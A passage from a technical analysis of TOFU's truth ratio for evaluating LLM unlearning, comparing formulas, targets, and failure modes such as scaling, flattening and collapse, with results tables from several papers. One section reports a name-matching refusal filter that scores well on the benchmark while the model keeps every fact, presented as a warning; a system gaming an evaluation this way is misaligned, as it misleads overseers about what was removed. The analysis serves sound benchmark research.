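The script also changes the multiple-choice probability score for real authors and world facts, using length-normalised probabilities where the paper uses raw ones. This can change which answer scores higher. For example, suppose the correct answer has four tokens with probability 0.8 each and a wrong answer has two tokens with probability 0.7 each. Their raw probabilities are 0.41 and 0.49, so the correct answer's share is 0.46. After length normalisation they are 0.8 and 0.7, and its share is 0.53.

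The script's choices may well be better than the paper's, but researchers who implement the paper's formulas will get different numbers from those who run the code, and both will call the result TOFU's truth ratio.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

For wrong answers with probabilities p₁ to p₅, the two averages are

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) ÷ 5

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5)

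The arithmetic and geometric means are equal if all five probabilities are the same. Otherwise the geometric mean is lower, so the code's ratio before folding is lower than the paper's and can make a model appear to favour the truth more.

The two formulas differ most when one wrong answer's probability is far from the others'. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.90 and the other four have 0.10 each. The paper's formula uses the arithmetic mean of the wrong answers, 0.26, which gives R = 0.87 and makes the model look close to indifferent. The code uses the geometric mean, 0.155, which gives R = 0.52, meaning that the model favours the correct answer nearly two to one.

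Neither average shows that one false answer is three times as likely as the true one. A participant in the GitHub discussion suggested dividing the highest probability among the wrong answers by the probability of the paraphrase, at least for the data the model should keep. This ratio is 3 in the example. It would be a stricter test of retained knowledge, because the true answer would have to be more likely than every wrong answer, but it would depend on a single wrong answer, which TOFU's average was meant to avoid.

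An unusually unlikely wrong answer has the opposite effect. If the correct answer and four of the wrong ones have probability 0.40 and the fifth wrong answer has 0.01, the arithmetic version gives R = 0.80 and the geometric version gives 0.48. With the geometric version, one implausible alternative can make a model look as if it has learned the fact, even though it gives the other five answers equal probability.

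This is because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Halving any one of the five probabilities lowers it by 13%, however likely that answer was. In the earlier example, halving the 0.90 would lower the arithmetic mean by 35%, while halving one of the 0.10s would lower it by only 4%. The arithmetic mean therefore mostly reflects the probabilities of the most likely wrong answers.

A practical argument for the geometric version is that the logarithm of the code's unfolded ratio equals the paraphrased answer's loss (the quantity that fine-tuning minimises) minus the average loss of the wrong answers. The advantage of the arithmetic version is that extremely low values, where small differences in wording can matter a lot, have little influence. Either version works if the evaluator applies the same one to the unlearned model and the retain model.

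### Higher, equal to 1, or equal to the retain model

The TOFU paper gives two different targets. A caption to its plots of unlearning runs states that on the forget set "higher Truth Ratio is better". Forget quality, however, is defined by how closely the unlearned model matches the retain model. The two targets agree early in unlearning, while R is below the retain model's value. Once R passes that value, a further rise counts as progress under the caption but as failure under forget quality.

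Later papers interpret the truth ratio in different ways. In Dorna and colleagues' version, "a higher value indicates stronger confidence in the correct response", so a higher score on the forget set is bad. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, which introduces an unlearning method of that name, treat a higher score on the forget set as good and take it to show "stronger reliability of unlearned outputs". That interpretation is odd because a high R on the forget set means that the true answers have become relatively less likely.

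Asif and Amiri's results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set show what depends on the target:

| Model | Truth ratio on the forget set | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 0.54 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.64 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| OFMU | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.82 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |

If a higher truth ratio is better, RMU scores best, above even the retrained model. Yet its forget quality is almost as bad as that of the model that has unlearned nothing. If the target is 0.69 instead, RMU ranks last among the four unlearning methods. DPO and NPO tie, each missing the target by 0.05, but only NPO passes the forget quality test. A model's average truth ratio can be close to the retrained model's even when its individual ratios are distributed very differently.

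The paper's overall score favors high values. Asif and Amiri divide each metric by the highest value any method achieved, then average the results. On the 5% set, OFMU has the highest truth ratio, 0.82, so it scores 1 on this part of the average. The retrained model's ratio is 0.67, so a method that matched it exactly would score only about 0.82 (0.67 divided by 0.82).

Their numbers look like folded ratios, although this is an inference. The retrained model scores higher than the one trained on all the data, which is the opposite of the order expected for T. Gradient ascent scores almost exactly 0 on the two larger forget sets. If R were unfolded, this would mean the model overwhelmingly preferred the true answers after being trained against them.

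#### The case for as much forgetting as possible

A developer who removes instructions for making a weapon may not care whether the model resembles a retain model, which is retrained without those instructions. A model that gives the true answer a very low probability is safer to release than one that might still guess it, and the developer can measure that probability without a retain model.

A model can consistently prefer false answers only if it has information about the true ones. If all six answers to a question were equally plausible, a model without that information would rank the true one last about one time in six, or on about 7 of the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set. A model that did so on all 40 would have to distinguish true answers from false ones, and its probabilities would reveal the facts, as with the one unusually unlikely birthplace. This matters less if outsiders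 see only a few written replies, so a high R may be acceptable for a model with private weights and unacceptable for one with public weights.

#### The case for indifference

Aiming for R = 1 seems to avoid both problems. If a model gives true and false answers the same probability, those probabilities can't be used to tell the answers apart. The evaluator also doesn't need a retain model.

A measurement in the GitHub discussion counts against this target. One participant computed the forget-set truth ratio of the base Phi model, which had not been trained on TOFU and so should have been the most indifferent. It scored 0.759, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models scored around 0.5. The participant concluded that the ratio does not simply measure indifference, and guessed that the best value it could reach was about 0.75.

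Folding may explain part of this. A model with R = 0.75 on half the questions and 1.33 on the other half has no overall preference for true or false answers, but its folded score is 0.75 on every question. The folded score can average 1 only if C and W are equal on every question. Some TOFU facts can also be guessed from an author's name, which would lower the score even without folding. The average of 0.759 doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

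Retrained models behave similarly, scoring between 0.64 and 0.70 in *OFMU* across two Llama models and all three forget sets. An evaluator who required a score of 1 would fail all of them. Worse, an unlearning method could get closer to 1 than retraining does by making the model give equal probabilities to answers that any informed reader would consider unequally likely, such as a Japanese and a Norwegian birthplace for an author with a Japanese name.

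The participant who defended the folding also objected that the formula compares one paraphrased answer with the average of several wrong ones, so it does not treat the answers alike even when the model has no reason to favour any of them. A symmetric alternative would rank all six answers by probability and record the position of the true one, much as the exposure measure does for planted secrets. If the answers were equally plausible, the true one's average position would be 3.5 for a model that did not know the fact. Guessable facts would still shift that average, so ranking would improve the formula but would not justify indifference as a target.

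#### The case for the retain model's value

The remaining option is to use the retain model's truth ratio as the target. This accounts for guessable facts, an awkward paraphrase and quirks of the formula, because they affect both the retain model and the unlearned model. The evaluator also doesn't have to work out which answers a model that never learned the facts should assign higher probability to.

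Where a retain model exists, its value is the best supported of the three targets. Without one, the evaluator needs a value from another source. The base Phi model's 0.759 is a candidate, but the untuned Llama-2-7B's failures in TOFU's own checks suggest that a value from before fine-tuning is only a rough guide.

### How the target reorders the methods

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods twice on TOFU, using Llama-3.2 1B. The results show that the choice of target can change which method appears to work.

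They score each method in three areas. What they call the memorisation score actually measures forgetting, so higher means less knowledge:

memorisation = harmonic mean of (1 − extraction strength), (1 − exact memorisation), (1 − paraphrased probability) and (1 − T)

The privacy score uses four membership inference metrics, not the truth ratio, to measure closeness to a retain model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the output of a classifier that detects gibberish in replies about the forgotten authors. The first ranking takes the harmonic mean of all three scores, and the second leaves out the privacy score.

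| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | With privacy (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.76 (2) |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.14 (8) |
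| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.69 (4) |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that corrects for answer length and needs no reference model. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the token to forget. AltPO trains a model to prefer invented but plausible facts.

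When closeness to the retain model no longer counts, GradDiff moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. GradDiff's memorisation score is a harmonic mean of four measures, so even with perfect results on the other three, it can reach 0.97 only if T is about 0.11 or lower. At a T of 0.11, wrong answers are about eight times as likely as the correct one, which is a more extreme version of the third made-up model.

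The retain model has a memorisation score of 0.31, almost the same as SimNPO's 0.32. Based on its memorisation and utility scores, its overall score without privacy should be about 0.47 (the paper's second table gives 0.58, apparently carried over from the first). Six of the eight methods would therefore score higher than the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

This is a strong argument against ranking methods by the amount of forgetting alone, though there are reasons to be cautious about how far GradDiff fell. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials per method to find good settings and chose the best by memorisation and utility, because a developer would not normally have the retain model needed to compute privacy scores. They therefore selected versions that had forgotten as much as possible, then ranked them on a score that penalises forgetting too much. A version of GradDiff that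 forgot less might have done better in the first ranking. The privacy scores also rely on membership inference metrics, which were among the least stable under quantisation in the same paper's tests.

Dorna and colleagues conclude that unlearning should stop once the model has returned to its "default" behaviour. That is sensible advice, but they could not follow it in their own tuning procedure, which had no measure of the default.

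### The versions in use in 2026

Papers from 2026 use different versions of the truth ratio. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *UnlearningSoup* that they use OpenUnlearning's formula, not TOFU's original. *Replay What Matters* describes the ratio for real authors and world facts with the wrong answers in the numerator, as in TOFU's paper. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* uses the logarithm of R.

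Yang and colleagues average the weights of several unlearned models in search of a better one. They measure forgetting by "erasing quality", which is ten times the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of four measures: extraction strength, ROUGE, paraphrased probability and T. A lower T always raises the score. If the other three measures were 0, their best value, the three made-up models would receive 6.7, 7.5 and 9.1, with the one that prefers wrong answers scoring highest. A model with T = 0.5 could not score above 8.0, however thoroughly it had forgotten.

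In Yang and colleagues' results on the 5% forget set with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whether one change counts as an improvement depends on the target value. GradDiff has a T of 0.439, so on average it favours the wrong answers. Merging several GradDiff models, with more weight on the better ones, raises T to 0.467 and lowers erasing quality from 8.36 to 8.20. An evaluator who wanted a low T would say that the ratio had got worse, while one who wanted indifference would say that it had improved. For NPO, the same kind of merging lowers T from 0.608 to 0.523, which both evaluators would consider an improvement. Neither could tell from these values which model was closer to retraining, because that requires the retain model's T.

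The logarithm used in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* has advantages over all three common formulas. It is 0 when true and false answers are equally likely, −0.69 when the true answer is twice as likely, and 0.69 when the false answers are twice as likely. It is therefore symmetric, like T, and it also shows which kind of answer is more likely, which folding hides. Among the three made-up models, it is −0.69 for the one that has learned the facts, −0.29 for the retain-like one, and 0.92 for the one that assigns more probability to wrong answers. The first is therefore 0.41 below the retain-like model, and the last is 1.20 above it.

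## What happens to the ratio when every answer becomes unlikely

Every version of the truth ratio compares answers with one another, so none measures how likely the answers are in absolute terms. The made-up model that resembled a retain model gave the paraphrase a length-normalised probability of 0.30 and the wrong answers 0.225, so its R was 0.75. A model that gives them 0.0004 and 0.0003 also has an R of 0.75, but it will almost never produce any of the six answers.

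Unlearning can make answers unlikely by scaling all their probabilities down together, by flattening the differences between them, or by destroying the model's ability to write about the subject. R responds differently in each case.

### Scaling every token

Suppose unlearning multiplies the probability of every answer token by the same factor s. The probability of an n-token answer falls by a factor of sⁿ, and taking the nth root turns this back into s. The factor then appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels:

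R = (s × W) ÷ (s × C) = W ÷ C

In the Montenegro example, s = 0.1 lowers the paraphrase from 0.80 to 0.08 and the average wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.04. R stays at 0.5, even though the raw probability of a ten-token answer falls by a factor of ten billion.

A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, a property that *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* uses in its unlearning method. All six answers can therefore become less likely only if something else, such as a refusal, a seventh answer or gibberish, becomes more likely, and R does not distinguish between these.

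Real training doesn't change every answer's probability by exactly the same factor, but TOFU's design brings the result close to that. The wrong answers copy the paraphrase's sentence pattern, so all six answers might open with "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is". The model receives identical text up to that point, so it assigns the opening the same probability in every answer. If unlearning makes this opening less likely, the change cancels out of the ratio as long as the answers are equally long. The score therefore doesn't measure damage to the wording the answers share.

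### When the answers differ in length

The cancellation is no longer exact if the whole answer loses a fixed factor, however many tokens it has. This is what happens when a model learns to refuse. Suppose it now begins its reply with "I'm sorry" in all but one case in a million, and its other predictions are unchanged. The first token of every answer becomes a million times less likely, and so does every answer as a whole. For a factor F, a paraphrase of n tokens and wrong answers of m tokens each,

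new R = old R × F^(1/m − 1/n)

With F = 0.000001, n = 10 and m = 12, the multiplier is 10^0.1, or 1.26. R rises by 26%, from 0.5 to 0.63, although the model's knowledge has not changed. If the wrong answers have eight tokens instead of twelve, R falls to 0.35, as if the model had gained knowledge.

The effect is small under mild suppression. A tenfold drop in probability raises R by only 4% for answers of ten and twelve tokens. When the drop is large, an evaluator can check for the effect by plotting each question's change in log R against 1/m − 1/n. If the points lie along a sloping line, length differences account for at least part of the change, and the slope estimates log F.

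### A filter that leaves no ratio

R stays the same for any s above 0, but at s = 0 it becomes 0 ÷ 0. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached this limit with a filter that does no unlearning. It searches each question and reply for the full name of an author the model is meant to forget. If it finds one, it replaces the model's reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

The filter blocked answers to every question in the 1% and 5% forget sets and to 99.7% of those in the 10% set, where one question-answer pair gave only an author's last name. It blocked no retain-set answers. The truth ratio is undefined because the filter gives zero probability to any answer that contains a forgotten author's name.

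The model behind the filter still has every fact, so an evaluator who runs it without the filter will find the same truth ratios as before. The filter might be enough for a company that shows users only filtered replies, provided that users always use the full name, but not for a model with public weights. Thaker and colleagues presented the filter as a warning about how easily a method can exploit a benchmark's format. They also point out that a fixed refusal does not match the behaviour of a retrained model, which is the goal in TOFU.

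### Flattening the preferences

Flattening reduces the differences between answers. A simple way to describe it is that each length-normalised probability p becomes

c × p^t

where t is between 0 and 1 and c is a constant. With the geometric average that TOFU's code uses, c cancels and the exponent applies to the whole ratio:

new R = (old R)^t

At t = 0.1, an R of 0.5 becomes 0.93. The formula is only approximate with the paper's arithmetic average, but the Montenegro probabilities still give 0.93. Raising a model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, has a similar effect, but c then varies somewhat between answers.

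| Change to the Montenegro model | Paraphrase | Average wrong answer | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Every token probability divided by 10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Every whole answer a million times less likely (10 and 12 tokens) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Flattening with t = 0.1 and c = 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.93 |

The answers in the last row are still in the same order, because raising numbers to a positive power preserves their order. Historical fiction is still the most likely of the six genres, and anyone who can read the probabilities can pick it out, even though an evaluator who wants R to be 1 would regard this row as a near-complete success. Someone who knows t can also undo the flattening, since 0.933 to the tenth power is 0.5 again.

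Flattening also keeps R on the same side of 1. It multiplies log R by t, which brings log R closer to 0 without changing its sign. A model that favoured the true answer before flattening will still favour it afterwards, though perhaps by very little.

### Collapse into incoherent text

A model can also lose the ability to write coherently about the forgotten subject. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked an NPO model about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father and got a string of fragments ending in "the link' link's". The truth ratio does not detect this because teacher forcing has the model predict each token from the preceding words of a supplied answer rather than from its own output, so R compares answers that the model would never have written.

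Mekala and colleagues added two scores based on the replies themselves. For forget utility, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gives each reply to a forget-set question 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question, and 0 otherwise. A clear refusal or a false but plausible answer gets 1, but a reply that changes the author's name gets 0. For cleanness indistinguishability, a small classifier estimates the probability that each reply is not gibberish. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares these probabilities for the unlearned model and the retain model, as forget quality does with R.

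The results below are for Llama 2 and the 10% forget set. AltPO, the researchers' own method, uses five invented answers per question here. The unlearning results are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Replies judged sensible | Average probability of not being gibberish | p-value for text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 100% | 0.93 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
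| Retain model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 100% | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.0032 |
| Gradient difference | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 1% | 0.16 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.72 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

NPO scores very well on TOFU's own measures, with a forget quality of 0.68, far above the pass mark, and no loss of utility. But only a fifth of its replies about the forgotten authors made sense to the judge, and the test on text quality clearly separated it from the retain model. The damage was smaller on smaller forget sets, where the judge accepted 35% of replies on the 5% set and 65% on the 1% set.

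The 20% figure is less certain than the general finding. An ablation table in the same paper lists NPO's forget utility as 0.52, with the same forget quality and model utility. The main table and the appendix both list 0.20, so 0.52 may be a mistake, but even if it is correct, about half the replies failed.

The tuning procedure may have favoured this kind of model. For each method, Mekala and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings (36 combinations for NPO) and kept the one with the best trade-off between forget quality and model utility. Neither measure uses replies about the forgotten authors, so a setting was not penalised for ruining those replies. But the same procedure selected AltPO's settings, and its replies stayed mostly coherent. They lost points because of small changes to authors' names.

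The p-value for text quality is harder to interpret than the judge's score. The model trained on all the data fails this test against the retain model (p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴), even though both write sensible replies to every question. On the 1% set, the judge accepted all of the DPO model's replies, but the model still failed (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶). It may have failed because near-identical refusals would all receive about the same classifier score, unlike a retain model's varied answers. A low p-value therefore shows that the replies differ in some way, and someone has to read them to find out how. With Llama 3.2 3B, AltPO itself failed (p = 2.8 × 10⁻⁵), although the judge accepted 86% of its replies.

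### When a retain model exposes flattening

Forget quality can detect flattening because a retain model usually assigns different probabilities to the answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* when they compared two versions of their unlearning method on TOFU's 10% set.

One unlearning method replaces the name of the person to be forgotten with someone else's, records the original model's predictions, and trains the model to make those predictions under the original name. One version uses a single replacement name, and the other averages the predictions for 20 names. Averaging spreads the probability over more answers. If the model gives each of 20 people a different birthplace with probability 0.8, the average gives each of those places only 0.04.

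The 20-name model had more truth ratios close to 1 than the retrained and single-name models, whose ratios were more extreme. The single-name model came closer to the retrained model and had higher forget quality than the 20-name model. In a separate experiment on real people, however, using more names made the model less likely to invent facts and more likely to say it had no information. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the number of names as a way to choose between resembling a retrained model and avoiding false claims.

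The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test always detects extreme flattening unless the retain model's ratios are also bunched around 1. If an unlearned model has R ≈ 1 on every question, its cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 1 at R = 1. The gap between the two models' curves is the share of the retain model's ratios below 1 just before the jump, and the share above 1 just after it. One of these shares must be at least half, so the largest gap, D, is at least 0.5. Even with 40 questions, that gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

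Partial flattening is harder to detect. If a model favoured the true answer on every question before unlearning, flattening leaves all its ratios below 1, so D is at least the share of the retain model's ratios above 1. With 200 questions, the largest D that passes is 0.135, so the flattened model must fail if the retain model favours the wrong answers on more than 13.5% of questions. With 40 questions, that share can reach 30% before failure is certain. If the retain model's ratios mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.9, a model whose ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 before flattening might well pass, because flattening with t = 0.4 changes that range to 0.62 to 0.87.

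Comparing a model's truth ratios with those of a retain model does not detect pure scaling. Once the ratios match, dividing every token probability by ten or by a thousand leaves forget quality exactly the same, because the factor cancels within each ratio before the test is run. NPO's results would fit this pattern, but Mekala and colleagues' table does not include the probabilities of the answers, so it is not enough to confirm that scaling is the reason.

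### Training towards uniform outputs

Some unlearning methods deliberately flatten the model's predictions. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) train the model to maximise the entropy of each next-token prediction on the forget set. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

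Yuan and colleagues chose this target because they distrust the retain model as a guide. GPT-4o classified a TOFU retain model's answers to 74% of the forget-set questions as made up. The researchers argue that if an unlearned model makes up answers about a real person, that person cannot tell whether the false answers come from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary errors. Other people may also believe these answers, and the person might then have to reveal the truth to correct them.

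If this training fully succeeds, the model gives every token the same probability and R is 1. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token has probability 1/V, so an answer of n tokens has probability (1/V)ⁿ and a length-normalised probability of 1/V, regardless of its content. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 0.00003 for true and false answers alike. Yuan and colleagues score forgetting partly with the folded ratio, so a fully uniform model scores perfectly on that part, even though sampling from it would produce random tokens.

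An R of 1 on every question can also indicate a faulty evaluation. In a GitHub issue on the TOFU code, *Getting truth ratio always 1*, a user reported a forget-set truth ratio of 1.0 at every unlearning step up to the thirtieth. Forgetting probably does not explain this, because the model knew the facts at the start and should have had a lower ratio in the first few steps. The user had changed the number format for the calculations, but the discussion does not establish a cause.

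#### Limiting how much to flatten

Newer methods flatten less of the distribution or stop earlier. *BLADE* (2026) sets a target fraction of the maximum entropy and stops training on a token once the model's prediction reaches it, since further training would needlessly disturb parts of the model that other knowledge depends on. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a target of one half, training on a token would stop when the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 179 tokens.

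*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens the probabilities of only the highest-scoring tokens. The paper notes that lowering the recorded token's probability does not guarantee a more uncertain model, because the probability may move to another token. If "Romance" replaces "Historical" with a probability of 0.95, the model is just as confident and R is well above 1. Flattening only the top candidates avoids this, but it won't necessarily bring R to 1, because some of TOFU's wrong answers may not be among those candidates.

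*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flattens predictions only where the reply states the fact. In "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", that means only the title. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer, where nine routine tokens have a probability of 0.95 each, making the prediction for the last token uniform gives every answer a length-normalised probability of about 0.34 and an R of 1. Making all ten predictions uniform also gives an R of 1, but the length-normalised probability falls to 0.00003. R is therefore the same for a model that has lost one fact and for one that can no longer write the sentence.

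#### Whether not knowing means being uniform

To support their target, Xu and colleagues asked the original model about fictitious facts it had never seen and found that its predictions had much higher entropy than on facts it had memorised. They conclude that unlearning should raise entropy towards the level for unseen facts. But their training objective rewards higher entropy without stopping at that level, so training could push entropy past it. The comparison is therefore better evidence for raising entropy than for aiming at a uniform distribution.

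A retain model may assign high probability to its wrong answers. Mekala and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to their own replies about the forgotten authors, which was 0.89 for the retain model, 0.78 for AltPO and 0.58 for NPO. They consider lower confidence desirable because it makes a model less likely to assert falsehoods, though they note that NPO's low score often came from nonsensical replies. Training AltPO on ten invented answers per question instead of five lowered its confidence to 0.65 and its forget quality from 0.74 to 0.25. A model can also match the retain model's confidence but favor different answers. With one invented answer per question, AltPO's confidence was 0.87, close to the retain model's, but its forget quality was only 0.06.

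*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* makes the general objection that a uniform target is correct only if the retain model's own predictions are uniform. They are not uniform if, for example, the retain model predicts a Japanese birthplace from a Japanese name. The paper makes a similar argument about suppression. If the retain model gives a group of answers a total probability of 0.30 and the unlearned model gives the same group less than 0.01, the two models differ by at least 0.29 on that group, however well they agree elsewhere.

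Methods that aim for uniform predictions do not always get a low forget quality, though. In the same paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B, Unilogit, which the paper classes as a uniform-target method, had forget qualities of 0.54, 0.39 and 0.16 on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets, all above the 0.05 threshold. Its model utility fell to 0.27 on the largest set. The paper does not report how flat Unilogit's predictions were, so the method may have passed because its predictions stayed well short of uniform.

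#### Flat multiple-choice answers

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions, where a uniform distribution covers a few answer letters instead of the whole vocabulary. It defines unlearning as reaching the same uncertainty as a model that never saw the fact, and contrasts this with obfuscation, which adds false associations and leaves the true one in place. The method generates 300 to 400 questions about each person to be forgotten and trains the model to give every option the same probability, while keeping its answers about other people unchanged.

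They tested it on real people with Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the single-name version of Liu and colleagues' method, which they class as obfuscation:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice entropy (maximum 1.61) | Refusals to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Single-name replacement | 36.7% | 1.10 | 9.2% |
| Flat multiple-choice training | 18.9% | 1.61 | 92.7% |

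Entropy alone could not rule out mild flattening, in which the true answer stays slightly ahead. The model's accuracy of 18.9% suggests that it did not, since random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time. The refusals are weaker evidence because Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, although nobody trained it on refusals directly.

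Results on yes/no questions, a format the training did not use, are less clear. When forced to answer, the flattened model answered yes to 78% of the true statements, to 58% of false ones built from the other method's training data, and to 66% of other false ones. Its entropy was 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69, so most of these answers were near coin flips. It still answered yes more often to true statements than to false ones, as it would if some knowledge had survived the flattening. But there were only 23 true statements, too few to settle the question, and Sun and colleagues note that a name alone can be enough for a model to infer a person's nationality.

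After unlearning with the single-name method, the model said yes to every statement about the forgotten people, true or false, but still chose the right option more often than chance. On TOFU, the same approach had come closer than the 20-name version to matching a retrained model. The two experiments used different data and models, so their results do not contradict each other, but a model that matches well on truth ratios still needs to be tested with questions in another form.

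#### The opposite approach

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* lowers entropy on the forget set, instead of raising it, to prevent leaks under repeated sampling. The paper found such leaks to be a considerable risk with NPO. As the entropy penalty grows stronger, the variety of replies to forget-set questions approaches zero. If the one remaining reply is harmless, repeated sampling reveals nothing. R could then take almost any value, because none of the six scored answers has to resemble that reply.

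### Measurements that separate the cases

The easiest addition is to report the paraphrase's probability and the wrong answers' average probability alongside R, since the evaluator has already computed both. If R matches the retain model's but the paraphrase is a thousand times less likely than under the retain model, either the answers' probabilities have been scaled down or the model has collapsed.

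To check whether flattening has hidden facts the model still knows, the evaluator can rank the six answers by probability, which also takes no extra computation. A model that ranks the true answer first on 38 of 40 questions has kept most of the facts, even if R is near 1 each time. A model choosing at random would rank it first on about 7, and the retain model's count shows how many more can be guessed. The evaluator can tell whether the predictions have become too flat by comparing their entropy with the retain model's at the tokens that state the fact.

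| Added measurement | Scaling | Flattening | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the paraphrase | Far below the retain model's | May look normal | Usually far below the retain model's |
| Rank of the true answer | Same as before unlearning | Same as before unlearning | Unpredictable |
| Entropy where the fact appears | May look normal | Above the retain model's | May be high or low |
| Judge's score for the replies | High if the model refuses clearly | High if the replies stay coherent | Low |

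Yuan and colleagues have a simpler way to detect repetitive text, without a judge. They compute the entropy of the token frequencies in a reply and divide it by the logarithm of the reply's length. Eight different tokens score 1, and one token repeated eight times scores 0. They apply this only to the retain set, but it would be just as useful on replies about the forgotten authors, where models such as the one that repeated "narratives" break down. Detecting gibberish made of varied tokens would still require the classifier or a judge.

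FADE's score would reflect any of these changes that altered the replies, but a single number would not show which change caused it. None of the measurements in the table can show that a fact is gone from the weights. Relearning tests this more directly, and the truth ratio scored only 0.43 for robustness there.

Asking two questions at once shows when unlearning has also suppressed answers the model should have kept. Thaker and colleagues paired a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right, whereas a model trained to refuse replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* ran a similar test with 232 paired questions on the 1% set and scored each answer about retained facts by its overlap with the correct answer. NPO scored 0.165, about a third lower than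 the retrained model's 0.246.

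## How the wrong answers and the paraphrase shape the score

Two evaluators using the same formula on the same model can get different truth ratios, because the ratio depends on the answers they wrote. In the experiment in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, a model that seemed to have forgotten no longer did once the correct answer was changed. Changing the wrong answers can also change the result, since the numerator is calculated entirely from them.

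### Why a model without the facts need not score 1

A model that was never trained on a fact still assigns some answers a higher probability than others. Thaker and colleagues asked a retrained model to name an author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, in 1952. The model had no training on this author, and its answer described him as known for historical fiction. In TOFU he is Nikolai Abilov, and his genre is African American literature. On a question about Abilov's genre, several common wrong answers would probably be more likely than the truth, so R would be above 1. Carmen Montenegro's genre is historical fiction, so the same default guess would push R below 1, although the model has equally little information about both authors.

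Jobs and names have the same effect. A parent is more likely to be a teacher than a game developer. If the question asks who was born in Astana, a common Kazakh name is a more likely answer than a rare one, and a Peruvian name is less likely than either.

Over many questions these preferences would roughly cancel if the true and false answers came from the same source, but in TOFU the sources differed. Maini and colleagues fixed attributes such as genre and the parents' jobs in advance, and GPT-4 then wrote the wrong answers by altering the correct one.

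Exam questions show that such a difference can matter. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) looked only at the answer options of questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. They retrieved Wikipedia passages and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. Wrong options written by language models often showed a similar pattern to those written by people. In these exams, the correct answer tends to be discussed more widely than the wrong ones. TOFU's correct answers are invented, and some are odd combinations, so its bias could favor either the correct answers or the wrong ones.

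### One model and two sets of wrong answers

In this made-up example, a model that was not trained on Montenegro gives the historical fiction sentence a length-normalised probability of 0.30. One evaluator compares that sentence with sentences naming common genres, and another compares it with sentences naming unlikely ones.

| Common genres | Probability | Unlikely genres | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
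| Romance | 0.40 | Cookery | 0.18 |
| Mystery | 0.36 | Travel guides | 0.17 |
| Fantasy | 0.33 | Heraldry | 0.15 |
| Science Fiction | 0.32 | Limericks | 0.13 |
| Thriller | 0.29 | Tax law | 0.12 |
| **Average** | 0.34 | **Average** | 0.15 |
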